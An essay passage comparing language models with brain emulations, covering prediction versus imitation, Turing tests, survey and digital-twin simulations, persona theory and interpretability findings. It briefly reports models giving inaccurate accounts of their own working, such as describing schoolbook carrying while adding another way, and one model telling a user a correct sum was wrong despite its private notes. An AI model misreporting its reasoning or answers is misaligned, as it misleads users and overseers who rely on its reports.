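Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate, thinks that "imitator" and "simulator" are both the wrong words. In Yudkowsky (2023), *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A web page might list products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply, but a network that sees the product first must factorise it to predict what follows, which is far harder. Scientists read their results off an instrument, but a network predicting their paper has to anticipate how the experiment turned out.

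People also make mistakes without trying, while a predictor has to know a person well enough to foresee which mistake will come next. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays someone error-prone without being error-prone herself. In another example, he imagines a person making up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Inventing "mongo" takes no great intelligence, but assigning it a 20 percent probability in advance would require understanding the speaker remarkably well. A predictor that did so would have a loss of about 2.3 bits on the word, compared with about 20 bits for one that gave it a one-in-a-million chance.

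Yudkowsky concluded from such cases that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks solved it by thinking as humans do. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that brains also work to reduce prediction error, for signals from the senses. The commenter argued that perfectly predicting everything that reaches a human retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet, and saw no clear way to rank the two tasks at realistic levels of skill, since GPT-4 predicts text better than humans but cannot do everything they do.

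Yudkowsky replied that he was answering people who thought a network trained on human text could never learn abilities beyond those of the writers. He is right on that narrower point, because the loss keeps falling as predictions improve, and nothing in its formula stops the improvement at human level. But how far a real network gets depends on its design, data and later training.

A task can be harder and still call for the same kind of thinking, so the narrower point does not show that predictors think differently from people. Much depends on whether the easiest way for a network to predict a text resembles what the writer did. It does not for prime factors, because the writer knew the factors first. For a simple argument, following the argument may be the easiest way to predict its next step. In other cases, several different methods would work. A programmer can often tell what a short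 program will print without tracing each processor instruction, and a network might likewise predict a person's conclusion by a shortcut the person never took.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about either. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input. So training a language model to predict text does not show that it lacks real thought.

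Even if predictive coding is right, brains and base models use their predictions differently. A child who expects an angry parent to shout does not shout as a result. A base model's output comes directly from its predictions, so it tends to write what people tend to write, and in this respect it is more of an imitator than a child is.

### Like print, or like a person?

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two co-authors think comparing language models to minds is a mistake. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they group the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number that buyers can act on without knowing those facts. A language model similarly condenses a vast body of text and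 lets people rearrange it, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery prose. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and millions of other letter writers.

Farrell and colleagues add that people have always used invented characters to pass on information, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. They hold that intelligent agents, by contrast, perceive and act on a changing world, revise their models of it as evidence comes in, and form new goals. They accept that a machine might one day do this, but argue that scaling up language models will not produce such a machine.

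This account explains where a model's knowledge comes from and why it represents no single writer, but it explains less well how the characters behave. Unlike Beatrix Potter's Peter Rabbit, a chatbot can answer questions its creators never considered. Farrell and colleagues also write that language models have no conception of truth and falsity, which is hard to reconcile with the Professor Smith experiment. Truthful examples on unrelated subjects made the answers more accurate, so something in the network must have distinguished a careful person's answers from a careless person's. Developers also now run language models as agents, with tools, memory and feedback from their surroundings, and these systems do some of what the article attributes only to intelligent agents. A system can serve society as a cultural technology and still contain working models of how people think.

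In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, argues that some sceptics have made their position impossible to refute. He describes how people decide in advance that a certain kind of being cannot have an ability, then explain away every display of it as imitation. One of his examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who wrote accomplished poetry in eighteenth-century Boston. Boston printers refused to publish her work because they did not believe an African woman had written it, and eighteen prominent men questioned her before vouching for her authorship. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, and no poem could have changed his mind because his view did not rest on the quality of her work.

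Gilestro proposes seven tests for recognising the pattern. Failing any one of three is enough for the diagnosis: the sceptic cannot name evidence that would change the verdict, relies on a missing quality that nobody could observe, or draws a conclusion that follows from what the thing is, whatever it does. The other four are warning signs that count only as a pattern:

- applying a stricter standard to machines than to people
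- changing the criteria once a machine has met them
- objecting to how a system works instead of what it does
- treating training data as disqualifying when human education is not

He asks sceptics to say beforehand what measurable result would persuade them, and to accept the same result as evidence in a human or an animal.

Farrell and colleagues partly meet this demand by naming abilities that researchers could test for. A claim that no output could ever count, because a statistical process produced it, does not meet it. But Gilestro defends the intelligence of language models, and an intelligent system need not be a copy of a human mind. His strongest claims are also about complete systems with tools and memory, and he makes very few claims about base models. So his argument removes one reason for denying that these systems think, but it does not show that pretraining copied human thought.

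### What text can pin down

Text can teach a network about a feature of the mind only if that feature affects what people write. Suppose that two states of mind, M₁ and M₂, satisfy

*p*(text | M₁) = *p*(text | M₂)

for every possible text in every context. No amount of text could then distinguish them, and the network's loss would be the same whichever one it represented. One could add a fourth type of author to Andreas's encyclopedia, who writes exactly what the first type writes but privately believes none of it. The network would have no way to separate the two.

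Text best captures what people express often and in many settings, such as grammar, common knowledge, ways of arguing, which opinions tend to go together, how people respond to praise or insult, and the mistakes they usually make. Diaries, novels and worked solutions to problems also provide some evidence of how thinking unfolds, but only of what people notice about their own thinking and choose to record.

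Other features of human minds leave fewer traces in text. A published proof seldom mentions the approaches that failed. Cyclists cannot say much about how they keep their balance. A thank-you letter may read the same whether the writer felt grateful or obliged, so a network could learn that both kinds of writer exist but be unable to tell which one wrote a given letter. According to The Decoder, researchers at Meta and New York University call text a "lossy compression of reality". They have studied how to train models on images and video as well as text. Video would show a network how a cyclist moves, but not what happens in the cyclist's brain.

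The amount of training text also limits what it can specify. Gilestro estimates that the training text for Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, was between 4 and 15 terabytes. The model takes up about 0.14 terabytes, so it cannot have stored all that text and must rely on patterns in it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a level 4 emulation of one brain would take up 8,000 terabytes, at least 500 times as much as the training text, which came from millions of people. A person's behaviour may depend on only a small part of this detail, and people's brains have much in common. The text could therefore reveal a good deal about what human minds share, while leaving most of any particular mind unspecified.

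When several mechanisms would predict the text equally well, the network's design and training procedure, rather than the people who wrote the text, determine which one a language model learns. A brain emulation would get its mechanism from the scanned brain.

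## How closely do language models behave like people?

A brain emulation would have to behave like one particular person, in front of people who know that person well. Researchers have mostly tested language models on easier tasks, such as passing for human in a chat with a stranger or predicting what people in general will choose. The models do very well at passing for human, but they do less well the closer a task comes to imitating one individual.

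### Passing for human

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. The interrogator chatted with both at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. A later version with 205 people lasted fifteen minutes. The machine won if the interrogator picked it as the human, so a machine that nobody could tell from a person would win half the time.

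| System | Told to play a character? | Minutes | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 5 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 | 17% |

The result depended heavily on the prompt. All the language models received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some recent news and details of the game. The successful versions also received a character to play, a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this character after trying five prompts on seven models. Without it, GPT-4.5's win rate halved. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the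 models can appear humanlike but seem less able to work out what that takes.

Interrogators compared each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and nobody had told the human witnesses to match that idea. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 percent therefore does not mean that it was more human than the humans. Most interrogators made small talk, and only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was a real person, since the models tended to know too much.

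The undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus life, did better than the online participants against every system. But shared culture is not always enough for judges to identify the model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finland in which the organisers had expected Finnish language and culture to expose the model. The judges' final verdict was right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

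### Predicting people in general

Predicting what participants in a psychology experiment actually did is a stricter test for a language model than passing for human, which only requires behaving as some person might. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a model built to make such predictions, in *Nature*. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than the mathematical models that psychologists had designed for the task.

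Critics replied that Centaur predicts people's answers without modelling how people arrive at them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall strings of up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for a task with an order to give one particular response every time, and Centaur often still predicted people's answers to the original task. It may have relied partly on each participant's earlier choices, which appear in the transcripts. Someone who has picked the left-hand option five times is likely to pick it again. A model can predict choices well this way without having the limits that shaped them. An em of a person who remembers seven digits would also remember about seven, because it would emulate that person's memory.

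Opinion researchers often need only the right proportions of each answer. They can measure the error by the total variation distance between the real shares *p* and the simulated shares *q*:

TVD = ½ Σ |*p*(answer) − *q*(answer)|

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives results for two recent assistants, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, after they saw a few examples. It measures the distance between real and simulated answers, which is 0.06 if 60 percent of real people and 66 percent of simulated people say yes to a yes-or-no question. Opus 5.5 had an average distance of about 0.06 on opinion surveys and 0.03 on a set of new questions. It got the direction of differences between groups right 81 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for Opus 5 and 77 percent for a statistical model based on demographics.

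Simulated samples can match real averages and still contain unrealistic people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,052 American adults and asked a model (Opus 5.5 in the current version) to answer as each of them. When the model knew only demographic facts such as age, race and politics, its answers varied 70 percent as much as real ones. Political ideology had an average correlation of 0.57 with other attitudes, compared with 0.26 among the real participants, so the simulated conservatives and liberals held the typical views of their side much more consistently than real ones do. In five psychology experiments, the simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2.

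Accuracy may also depend on who is being simulated. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that models more accurately imitated people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues also found a gap by education, which was 6.9 percentage points when the model had only demographic facts. With much more information about each person, the gap fell to 2.7 points, no larger than the gap in how consistently participants answered the same questions twice.

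### Predicting one person's answers

Peng and colleagues tested whether detailed information lets a model imitate an individual. Their participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. The researchers put each person's answers into a model's prompt to create a "digital twin", then gave the same new questions to 1,784 people and their twins. There were 19 studies and 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article. The score for accuracy was

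accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 0.83. The correlation in the table shows how well the twins captured differences between people, for example who was more willing to share the article.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
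| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy very little over the 14 demographic facts. They helped more with ranking people, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins differed from one another less than the people did. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly. In a well-known experiment on defaults, they tended to stick with the preselected option, as people do, but not in a newly designed version, so they may have been repeating published findings about human behaviour. Peng and colleagues got worse results when they built twins on Centaur instead of GPT-4.1, but they suggest that the cause may be the older Llama model underneath Centaur or their own formatting.

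Park and colleagues got better results from interviews. An AI interviewer spent about two hours talking with each of the 1,052 participants about their life story and views on society. The researchers gave each transcript to a model and asked it to respond as that person would to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They removed questions that overlapped substantively with the interview.

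People do not always answer the same way twice, so the participants retook the survey after two weeks. They matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this figure. By that measure, the agents in the first version of the study were 85 percent as accurate as the participants themselves, which is the study's best-known result and the one *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats. Guessing the most common answer to every question for every participant would score 75 percent on the same measure. The last column below instead shows how much of the gap between that simple guess and the participants' own consistency each method closes, using the current results.

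| Source of the answers | Matches the person | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Closing two-thirds of the gap is a substantial success, but it may not require anything like a copy of a mind. Decision trees, a standard statistical method that does not model language, scored 72.6 percent using demographics and other survey answers, though they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. In the interviews, participants had also stated the answer to about one question in ten outright, and had given grounds for inferring about four in ten more.

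The interviews did not help predict what people did with real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed a person's choice by 0.29 on average. Guessing that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. The simulations favoured the choices that earn the most more than people did. People may describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act when generosity costs them money.

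The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Park and colleagues mostly asked about settled attitudes, which a life story can reveal, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions were about reactions to unfamiliar material. Peng and colleagues also tried the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but neither did better than GPT-4.1.

### Post-training and human likeness

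The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen has published millions of words online, so language models have had plenty of opportunity to learn his style. He writes in *Guardian Angels* that GPT-3 seemed to understand "Gwern" better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the newer model is about a hundred times larger and far more intelligent. He blames post-training, which he thinks fixes one assistant personality in the network and makes it hard for the network to take on any other.

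This is one writer's impression, not a controlled comparison, though he is unusually well placed to judge. Gwern also mentions that AI companies stop their models from writing in a named author's style, apparently for fear of copyright claims. Poor imitations may be partly due to this restriction.

There is a mathematical reason to expect post-training to reduce variety. Developers commonly reward answers that people prefer while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting probabilities. The ideal result of this training changes the odds between two answers, A and B, as follows:

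new odds = old odds × exp((reward for A − reward for B) / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier tea example, a good predictor gives "milk" a probability of 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. If raters slightly prefer the more familiar answer, and the difference in reward is twice β, the odds become about 30 to 1. The model then outputs "milk" 97 percent of the time. This may make it a more agreeable assistant, but it models tea drinkers less accurately than before.

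Reading times give a separate measure of human likeness. People spend longer on words they did not expect, so researchers check whether readers slow down on the words to which a model assigns low probability. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained to follow instructions often predicted reading times worse than base models that were equally good at predicting text. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that larger base models also predicted reading times worse than smaller ones. The larger models had learned so much that names, for example, were more predictable to them than to people. So greater ability can reduce the resemblance even without post-training.

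The evidence from surveys is more mixed. Park and colleagues note that, given only demographic facts, GPT-4o, an older model, reproduced nearly the full spread of people's answers, while Opus 5.5 gave answers that were too similar to one another. But when both models had interviews and survey answers, Opus 5.5 corrected more of the errors in average answers than GPT-4o did. A more capable model can make better use of information about a person, but it also has more knowledge that it must keep out of its answers when the person lacks it.

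Further training can restore some of the resemblance. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model than the leading assistants, on other participants' interviews and answers. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, above the 72.8 percent that Opus 5.5 reached with prompts alone. But the fine-tuned model had seen other people's answers to the same questions, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. In the economic games, it gave the same answer for nearly every participant.

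Gwern proposes giving each user a "guardian angel", a separate model trained "in the spirit of uploading". Developers would start with a network that had kept its variety, then train it on the user's emails, chats and other writing. They would keep updating its weights as new text arrived, a method called dynamic evaluation, so that corrections would have a lasting effect. The model would also choose informative questions to ask the user, and consult them whenever it could not confidently predict what they would want. Gwern expects it to do most of the user's work, while the user decides what is worth doing.

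In summer 2026 he was exploring a first prototype, using about a gigabyte of his own text and a model with fewer than 100 billion weights. The model would be trained to predict his recent comments, which it had not seen. One test would be whether it could turn one sentence about a topic into an essay he would publish under his own name. He has founded a company to develop the idea, so he has a stake in its success.

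Gwern's proposal is easier to achieve than brain emulation partly because he defines a person by their personality, values and preferences, and excludes their memories of their own life. He thinks the main differences between people might fit into a few thousand bits, far less than a brain scan would record. A guardian angel could therefore succeed without any record of its user's wedding, which an em would need to remember. Gwern also wants the model to produce better work than the user would, which a faithful copy would not do.

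### Judges who know the original

Two studies in 2026 asked people to tell someone they knew from an imitation of that person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of one volunteer from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using about ten years of the volunteer's private messages, some 72,000 in all. Some imitations were fine-tuned on the messages, some looked up relevant old messages before replying, and some combined the two methods. Judges then saw the volunteer's real reply to a question mixed in with the imitations' replies, and ranked them all by how likely each was to be the volunteer's.

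Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the imitations to the real replies. Seven acquaintances who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first more often than any imitation. Fine-tuning helped most with the volunteer's style, and looking up old messages helped most with opinions. The study shows how much the choice of judge matters, but it used a small model, so it is weak evidence of what a leading model could do.

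*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used live conversation and a larger, though now old, model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study first tested how well friends can recognise one another in text. In groups of three, one person questioned two friends for up to ten minutes. One friend behaved naturally and the other pretended to be the first. The questioners identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing.

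The researchers then built an imitation of the lead author, Muhammad Rizky Wellyanto. They gave the model a personality profile, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty friends who had known him for two to thirteen years took part without knowing that an AI was involved. When the AI and a human friend both pretended to be Wellyanto, the questioner chose the AI as the real one in 7 of 10 rounds. When the real Wellyanto competed with the AI, the questioner chose him in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance. With so few rounds, the true rate at which friends would choose the real Wellyanto over the AI could be anywhere from 43 to 82 percent.

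Friends who saw through the imitation of Wellyanto said it overused his emojis and catchphrases, repeated itself and failed to push back when insulted. One recognised the real Wellyanto because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The AI, in the same conversation, did not take up the reference. But when the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

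This is the closest anyone has come to testing a language model by the standard for an em, but it was a much easier test. The players had to discuss set problems, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions. Under these conditions, friends could not reliably tell even two people apart in the human rounds. An em that took over its original's job would have to satisfy colleagues, friends and family for months or years, and they could ask about anything the original had done. Language models have passed as strangers and predicted many of the opinions of people who described themselves at length, but no experiment has shown one passing as a particular person among people who are free to question it in this way.

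## Are the workings inside a language model humanlike or alien?

A brain emulation would have humanlike workings because engineers would have copied them from a brain. A language model was trained only to match what people wrote, so its humanlike conversation could come from very different machinery. Behavioural tests cannot settle whether its workings are humanlike, but interpretability researchers can now read and alter some of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

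### The model and its character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, base their theory in *The Persona Selection Model* on a distinction that users of AI assistants rarely make, between the trained network and the character that answers them.

In pretraining, a network learns to continue text by real people, fictional characters and machines, and so acquires a large stock of personas. Developers then give it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and it predicts what the Assistant would say next. At first the Assistant could be almost anyone, including someone rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence about who the Assistant is, because some characters would be likelier than others to give that answer. For any two characters, A and B:

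new odds of A over B = old odds × *p*(answer | A) / *p*(answer | B)

Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. Suppose the odds that a speaker is from the nineteenth century rather than the present start at 1 to 1,000, and that a nineteenth-century speaker is ten times as likely as a modern one to use each archaic name. After three examples the odds are even, and after five they are 100 to 1. None of the examples mentions the number of states, but a speaker from that period would have said 38.

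Training does not carry out this sum explicitly, and Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat post-training as only an update of this kind. Under their theory, a model can also learn new skills in post-training, such as the syntax for using software tools.

They compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and similarly, we can describe the Assistant's beliefs and wishes without attributing them to the network. The comparison helps explain some odd behaviour. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. While running a vending machine business, it told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. No developer would train an assistant to say it owns a blazer, but a model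 that built the Assistant mostly from human characters might well have it say so.

One critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well, and that surprising predictions made in advance would be more convincing. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to dismiss. The theory does predict that the Assistant consists largely of material that was there before post-training, and researchers can check this inside the network.

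### What was there before post-training

For each token, every layer of a network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. They often find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each list down into a few active "features". Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on the post-trained version, so post-training seems to leave most features in place. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features that were active when people in the training text were being secretive or sarcastic. Turning up these features while the Assistant was speaking made it secretive or sarcastic too.

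Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a simpler way to find a trait. They instruct a model to show the trait in one set of answers and its opposite in another, then subtract the average activations:

persona vector = average while showing the trait − average while showing the opposite

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations as the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests subtracting the vector to correct unwanted traits that later training has introduced.

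Persona vectors form very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. Base models do not follow instructions reliably, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text with what he would do, for example on finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They found usable vectors after about 0.22 percent of pretraining. The vectors may have formed earlier, but the method only works once a model can write coherent text. The vector for "evil" had nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. The early vectors pointed in noticeably different directions from the final ones, but they still changed the behaviour of the fully post-trained model.

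The Assistant also has a recognisable place among the characters. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant lay almost at the professional end. Pushing a model's activations slightly away from that end made the model more likely to claim a different identity, and pushing them further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

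Lu and colleagues then fed responses written by the post-trained version of Gemma 2 27B to the base version, and found nearly identical directions. The base model therefore already sorted such text in much the same way, although it had not written the text itself.

This evidence strongly supports the claim that post-training builds the Assistant from human and fictional characters. It is less informative about the network as a whole. Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from pretraining may also be the easiest to interpret, so researchers may be overlooking features that are harder to interpret. Some features appear only after post-training. In one study they made up less than 1 percent of the total, and they often related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. Nobody yet knows how much of the model's behaviour depends on them.

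### A workspace for silent reasoning

Some of the strongest evidence for a humanlike organisation comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). According to global workspace theory, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared channel that the other systems can read.

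Anthropic's researchers looked for something similar in Claude. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activations that made Claude more likely to say that word later. These patterns revealed intermediate steps that never appeared in the text. When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" became active, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so all four answers drew on the same representation.

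When the researchers suppressed the most active of these patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but its performance on problems that need several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. This resembles how people speak grammatically without conscious effort but need it to work something out. Telling Claude not to think about something partly activated the pattern for it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

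The workspace was already present in the base model, so training the model to be the Assistant did not create it. Nobody designed it. Brains and language models learn in very different ways, but they may have arrived at a similar solution because any system that reasons in steps benefits from a shared place to keep intermediate results. If so, the resemblance would be real, but the model would not have inherited it from human writers.

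The method also favours familiar findings. It searches for patterns linked to words, so it could hardly detect a concept that people have no word for, and the workspace accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model. Outside experts did have some influence on the report. Two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory questioned one of its authors over several rounds, and Anthropic revised it partly in response, as Dehaene and Naccache (2026) recount in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

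### How a model adds 36 and 59

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together these are enough to fix the answer, since a total between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 must be 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

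Other researchers have found stranger details. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three mid-sized models represented numbers on a helix, a spiral that records a number's size along its length and its position in repeating cycles around it. Each cycle works like a clock face. On a clock with *T* hours, the number *n* lies at the angle

angle = 360° × *n* / *T*

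and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The interpretability company Goodfire likewise describes a module in a language model that solves several small clock problems at once. For 36 + 59, they would be:

| Hours on the clock | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

The first row shows that the answer is odd, the second shows that it is a multiple of 5, and the third shows that it ends in 5. A larger clock or a rough estimate gives the rest of the answer.

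The mismatch between method and explanation is consistent with what a model can learn from text. Many people have written down how to carry the one, so a model can learn that explanation by imitation. Hardly anyone has described what their brain does when they add two numbers in their head, so the model had to develop its own method during training that gave the right answers.

This is good evidence that a model's account of its own working can be wrong, but weaker evidence that the working is alien. People also give confident and mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision. The schoolbook method describes steps on paper, and nobody expects to find it in individual nerve cells. Brains also use repeating codes. Grid cells, which help mammals keep track of where they are, fire in patterns that repeat at several different spacings. If researchers examined an em cell by cell, they would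 probably find routines that seemed just as odd to the person it came from. To show that models add in an inhuman way, researchers would need an equally detailed account of a person adding, which they do not have.

### Mistakes people do not make

Language models have made mistakes that a person who knew as much would be unlikely to make. They have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the Rs in "strawberry" when they could already do advanced mathematics. They have also given bizarre answers to well-known riddles with a detail changed. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed in its private notes that this was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then corrected itself.

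Marks and colleagues reply that a limited author can write a humanlike character badly. If a character in a story says water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right temperature, or may have chosen the number for a hidden purpose, such as sending a coded message to certain readers. Only the hidden purpose would count against the view that the author is trying to portray a believable character. They think most strange mistakes by AI assistants are failures of ability. For example, the network receives "strawberry" as one or more tokens, not as ten separate letters.

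This is a reasonable defence, but it could excuse almost any unhumanlike behaviour. It becomes testable if we add the prediction that mistakes due to limited ability should become rarer as models improve, but behaviour that serves another purpose need not. The defence also implies an important difference from ems. In a faithful emulation, the same mechanism would produce a person's character and their arithmetic, so neither could be much more or less human than the other. In a language model, the character can be convincingly human while the network producing it fails in ways no human would.

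Some unhumanlike features are not mistakes. A model can write a whole file of working code without tiring, then start its next session with no memory of the project except the notes it left. One critic of the persona selection model offered to bet that a language model trained on an alien civilisation's writing would have more in common with our language models than ours have with us. Another participant answered that a model trained on Klingon text could not predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma, because it would know nothing about humans. Both could be right, because the training text determines whom a model can portray, while the network's design and the way people run it determine much of how it works.

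### Comparing models with brains

A more direct approach is to compare a model's activations with recordings of brain activity. In a typical experiment, volunteers lie in a brain scanner and listen to a story. The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. Researchers give the same story to a language model and fit a formula that predicts the signal in each block from the model's activations:

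predicted signal = weights × activations + constant

Researchers fit the weights on part of the story and test them on the rest. The "brain score" is the correlation between the predicted and real signals, averaged over blocks and people. A score of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect match. Because the recordings are noisy, they often divide the result by an estimate of the best score any model could achieve.

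Language models predict brain activity well above chance. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 open models with fMRI recordings and found that their middle layers matched the brain better than their final ones. Training the models to follow instructions improved the match. In other work, the same kind of training often made models worse on another measure of human likeness, how well they predict the time people spend reading each word.

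The brain score has two main weaknesses as evidence of humanlike working. The first is that a model may get credit for something trivial. An fMRI signal changes slowly, so each moment resembles those just before and after it. If researchers choose test moments at random from the whole recording, a method that copies neighbouring moments will do well without any information about language. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that, on data tested this way, a simple measure of closeness in time beat the language models. They also found that two simple features, the length of a sentence and its position within the passage, explained the scores of untrained networks. Testing on whole passages not used to fit the formula removes much of the first problem.

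The other weakness is that two systems can represent the same information without processing it in the same way. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested listeners in Mandarin, English and French, and found the match in all three languages. But a measure of prediction did not pick out the layers with the best brain scores, as it should have if the match arose because brains and models both work by predicting the next word. A measure of how far each layer compresses its information did no better. The results fitted a simpler explanation, that brains and models both represent stable relationships between the meanings of words.

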